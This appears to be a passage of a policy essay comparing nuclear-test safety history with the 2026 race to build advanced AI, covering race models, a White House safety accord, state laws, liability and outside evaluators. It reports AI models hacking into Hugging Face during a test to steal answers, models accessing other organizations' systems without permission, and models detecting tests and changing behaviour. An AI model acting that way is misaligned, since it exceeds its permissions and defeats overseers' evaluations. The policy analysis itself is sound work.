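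The precautions missing from the nuclear tests don't fit the 2013 model well. In that model, safety always slows a team down, so a team that could become safer without losing speed would do so. Warning downwinders about contaminated milk would not have delayed the testers, unless it had led to the closing of the Nevada site.

The models also differ from nuclear testing in who gets hurt. In the models, a disaster ruins the competitors too, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. Fallout from the tests mostly harmed soldiers under orders and people living downwind of sites the government had picked, while the officials who approved the tests usually risked little.

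A small change to the 2013 model shows why this matters. Suppose a disaster harms only the winner's people, and each government gives this harm a weight *w*. Winning with safety *s* is then worth 1 − *w*(1 − *s*), and losing is worth 1 − *e*, however careless the winner is. The table shows what the leader does with a lead of 0.3 and enmity *e* of 0.4.

| Weight given to harm (*w*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
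|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 70% |

When governments give full weight to harm to bystanders, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, compared with 25 percent when a disaster hits both sides. The follower has less reason to undercut the leader because it can drop out without suffering from the leader's mistakes. But governments can discount harm to bystanders more easily than their own ruin, and as that weight (*w*) falls, the race becomes far more dangerous than the original one.

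If enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent at every weight from 0 to 1. Losing is then at least as bad for the follower as a certain disaster among its own people, so it would accept almost any risk of disaster to win, even if it cares about them fully. In a race that bitter, we can't tell how much a government cares about its people from how much danger it accepts.

The Cold War arms race, however, had no single finish line. The two governments held hundreds of tests, most of which added a little radiation instead of risking one great disaster. A government could wait a few weeks for better weather without losing the race, so it could usually take more precautions than a team in the model.

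## How far does the record carry over to companies and states racing to build AI?

The nuclear tests are a useful precedent for AI harm that falls on outsiders and is hard to trace, because AI developers, like the agencies that ran the tests, set most of their own safety rules. The comparison is weak for a sudden catastrophe that could also kill the developers, and nobody can calculate the chance of one from a measured dose, as is possible for harm from radiation. In 2026 some AI companies disclosed accidents and gave outside evaluators access. But they gave that access voluntarily, and no American law limited how fast they could develop AI.

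### How scholars use nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorts them into four areas:

- the early years of the technology, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments discussed international control of the bomb
- strategy between rival states, including deterrence and arms races
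- international institutions and treaties, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites
- safety regulation at home, where authors look at nuclear power plants, aviation, medicines and finance

The precedents she describes do not include the exposure of soldiers or downwinders to nuclear tests. Her listed search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about fallout, so she could have missed some work on it. Still, few authors seem to have used this precedent. Most authors ask how to control a dangerous technology or avoid a war, while the tests bear on how a government treats its own people when it is trying to stay ahead.

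Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the analogy can still provide concepts, warnings and ambitious proposals, and that even learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

Her defense is reasonable, but if similarities and differences both count as useful, no evidence could show that the analogy is bad. The analogy is easier to test if we first name the conditions that led officials to neglect delayed harm. In the nuclear tests, the agencies set their own limits, other people bore the harm, the harm was hard to trace, officials kept it secret, and the consequences came decades later. If AI developers work under the same conditions, we should expect them to neglect delayed harm too.

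*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AI with past arms races more directly. It identifies three dangers in a race to build AI far more capable than people: a rival could win, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI. It quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

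The warning is a prediction, and no official has said that such a risk is acceptable. An official who thought defeat was almost as bad as extinction might give every death full weight and still accept the risk. But if losing control of AI killed everyone, a 10 percent risk would mean about 34 million expected American deaths, more than 2,000 times the roughly 14,500 cancer deaths at the upper end of the usual estimates for Nevada fallout.

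### Who sets the limits?

The AEC both built the weapons and decided how much fallout a town could receive. American AI companies likewise decide which safety tests their own models must pass. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws passed in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Under such a law, a company writes and publishes its own safety framework. Officials and the public can then check whether the company kept its promises, but the law does little to make those promises strict.

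The main federal measure is also a set of promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, with leaders of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

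1. They will monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and make sure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will check them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although the signers wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Gan points out that it has no penalties and does not limit speed. In his model, it fails to slow the race because each company gains as much as before by going faster. At the end of November,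 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signer, was still asking Congress for legislation.

The AEC's health division reported to the same commissioners who ran the weapons program. Under the accord, the internal team and the outside auditor report to the board of the company they are checking. The outside auditor improves on the AEC's arrangement, but one that the company picks and pays has a reason not to offend it.

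Government regulators could be more independent of AI companies than the AEC was of its own weapons program. But a government can promote AI while regulating it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

### Who bears the harm, and can they trace it?

In summer 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and told the police, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Like the people of St. George, these organizations had not agreed to take part in a test.

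But Hugging Face could see what had happened to it, because a break-in leaves records that the victim can examine. Parents in Utah had no way to see iodine in their children's milk. Because victims can discover break-ins, AI companies have a strong reason to prevent them, much as the AEC had a strong reason to prevent burns and radiation sickness. In line with this, the accord's signers promised specifically to stop models from hacking, after three of the companies had disclosed such incidents.

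Other AI harms are more like cancer, in that their cause is hard to identify. If a teenager becomes depressed after months of talking to a chatbot, the family can rarely know whether the chatbot was the cause. Dangerous flaws in a model can also stay hidden. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers reward a model for what it does without knowing why it does it, and that current models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and cause harm much later, just as a soldier's badge could look reassuring because it did not register neutrons.

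A loss of control over AI could also kill the executives who took the risk, which gives them a selfish reason for caution that officials in Washington did not have about fallout in Utah. This protects only partly, because competitors in the race models accept a lot of danger even when a disaster would ruin them too. The selfish reason also doesn't apply to slower harms, from which executives are at least as sheltered as AEC commissioners were.

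The AEC could choose a test site with few people downwind, but AI that escapes its developer's control, or that criminals misuse, can reach any country with an internet connection. The United States and China therefore have a stronger interest in each other's precautions than the Cold War rivals did. China would benefit if American companies kept control of their AI, whereas the Soviet Union gained nothing when Americans took precautions against fallout in milk.

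### Risk without a unit

Radiation has a unit of dose, and scientists eventually worked out how much cancer a given dose causes. ACHRE could therefore estimate how many atomic veterans the tests had killed and how uncertain that estimate was. AI has no agreed unit of dose or measured risk rate. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI is a large threat to human survival or that it is no threat. Gan runs his model with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and again with 25 percent, and presents both figures as illustrations.

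Officials in 1950 did not have a reliable risk rate for cancer either, but they set exposure limits in roentgens, so we can tell that the Army doubled its limit for soldiers in 1953. If an AI company replaces one carefully worded safety rule with another, outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the new rule is looser.

Some of the researchers in Hatz's review recommend "affirmative safety", a principle from nuclear power regulation that requires developers to show that a risk is below a set level before they go ahead. The Pentagon reasoned the opposite way in its December 1952 report, supporting a higher dose limit because there was no evidence of injury within certain limits. For AI, however, the developer would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure. A regulator would have to decide whether to accept the developer's judgment or stop the work, and might often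 be wrong either way.

### Secrecy and debate

People can argue about AI far more openly than they could about nuclear tests. Soldiers at Totskoye had to keep silent for 25 years, whereas in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. In 1954 the AEC's general manager assured Utah that the testers took every conceivable precaution. Anthropic, according to Basu, warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

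Admitting a general danger is easier than admitting a particular failure. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the warnings were dismissed just as Shields Warren's objection to moving troops closer to the bombs was in 1952. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) in which a coalition of organizations wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

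In the clearest test of secrecy in 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, see internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the speedup. Anthropic also removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's published assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster.

That reason may be sound, since details of how to speed up research are more useful to a competitor than a villager's blood test was to a foreign government. But readers cannot check it without seeing the evidence. METR did see the evidence, though, and criticized the company in public. That is the important difference from the 1950s, when the page recording Kazakh doctors' disagreement with Moscow's specialists disappeared from the report.

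### Who would pay?

Most atomic veterans and downwinders lost in court because of rules that protected the government. Those rules would not ordinarily protect an AI company that harmed people in the course of its own business, so victims could sue at once instead of waiting decades for Congress to pay them. They would still have to prove that AI had caused the harm, which is hard for the same reasons that it is hard to prove radiation caused a particular person's cancer.

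A catastrophe could also cost more than any company has. Anthropic hopes to be worth more than $2 trillion. At the $10 million per death implied by the NRC's guideline, $2 trillion would cover 200,000 deaths, and the company would be worth far less after such a disaster. Fines are much smaller. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

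Hatz's review includes a proposal to adapt the liability rules for nuclear power to AI. These rules often make a plant's operator responsible for an accident and require it to carry insurance, but they may also cap what it owes or have the government cover part of the cost. Requiring insurance could give insurers a financial reason to check an AI developer's precautions, but a cap or government guarantee could weaken that incentive. The contractors at the nuclear tests had little money at stake because the government had promised to reimburse them.

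### Does slowing down help rivals?

Experts told Fortune that an AI company cannot credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk falling behind less careful rivals. Gan's model partly supports this. When one company slows to the pace that would be best for all, the others slow only part of the way, so the danger falls much less than it would under a common rule.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes such a rule. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, and to limit how fast companies can use AI to build stronger AI. Companies might, for example, have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. He opposes a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has already voluntarily brought in evaluators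 who work inside the company, and OpenAI announced similar agreements in November.

Amodei's proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is using regulation to protect itself from competitors. The charge is plausible because Anthropic is one of the leaders, and a speed limit could help it stay there. But a rule can serve a leader's interests and still protect people. Eisenhower's advisers liked a test ban partly because the United States was ahead, and the 1963 ban still spared people a lot of fallout. A better test of Amodei's plan is whether the government would set the limits and whether they would bind Anthropic as tightly as everyone else.

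The foreign rival is a harder problem because Congress cannot bind Chinese developers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They add that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a government determined to win at any cost would probably not do. Their evidence about China comes mainly from its public statements and actions, so a secret program could prove them wrong.

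Some people argue that the United States should race because a large lead would give it time to make AI safe. In the race models, a bigger lead does let the leader take more precautions, but the leader must also choose to use the time that way. The United States was willing to pause nuclear testing in 1958, when it thought it was ahead. But it had been ahead for most of the decade and had not used its lead to protect children from contaminated milk.

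Even if China is racing, that can justify only shortcuts that save time. California requires AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours. Such a report takes almost no time, like a warning to downwinders about contaminated milk. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out its law to affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

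A wait of 60 to 90 days is different because it has a real drawback. In 1955, Lewis Strauss suggested moving two large bombs to the Pacific, which he guessed would cause the same delay. His colleagues refused without estimating how many illnesses the move would prevent. Congress would face a similar choice with Amodei's plan, also without a good estimate of the harm.

### Practical lessons

The table rates how strongly the nuclear record supports each lesson for AI.

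| Lesson | Basis in the nuclear record | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions that cost little time, whatever a rival does | Canned milk for the youngest children near St. George would have cost about $5,000 and delayed nothing | Strong |
| Do not let the promoter of a technology be its only safety regulator | The AEC and the Soviet nuclear health service both had conflicting duties, and both neglected delayed harm | Strong |
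| Give inspectors a legal right to enter and to publish | Doctors kept quiet about cancer so that mine owners would let them in | Strong |
| Measure and record before anyone has proved harm | Most soldiers in 1953 had no badge, and the AEC had no method ready for testing milk | Strong |
| Make developers pay for risk when they create it | Payments came decades late, but nobody tried charging the testers at the time | Weak |
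| Agree with rivals to slow down | The pause of 1958 and the treaty of 1963 | Weak |

Separating the regulator from the promoter is necessary but may not be enough. The states were independent of the AEC and still took years to make uranium mines safe. The Navy's Bureau of Medicine did better in 1952 because it could refuse a dangerous training exercise. An AI regulator would need the power to stop a test or a release. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but the power to stop work was not among its main requests.

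The lesson about inspectors applies to the evaluators now working inside AI companies. The Public Health Service was independent of the mine owners, but it needed their permission to examine the miners and kept silent about the danger to get it. METR has more freedom than those doctors, since Anthropic can remove some details from METR's reports but cannot veto them. However, Anthropic granted this access and could withdraw it, so unless evaluators have a legal right of access, those that want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

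The lesson about agreements is weak because the test ban had two advantages that an AI agreement may lack. Other countries could detect open-air explosions from far away, and the rivals could keep developing weapons through underground tests. Hatz describes work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty by concentrating on advanced chips. But other researchers in her review point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model spreads it in a way that has no nuclear parallel. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. They think joint research on AI safety could succeed even if limits on development fail.
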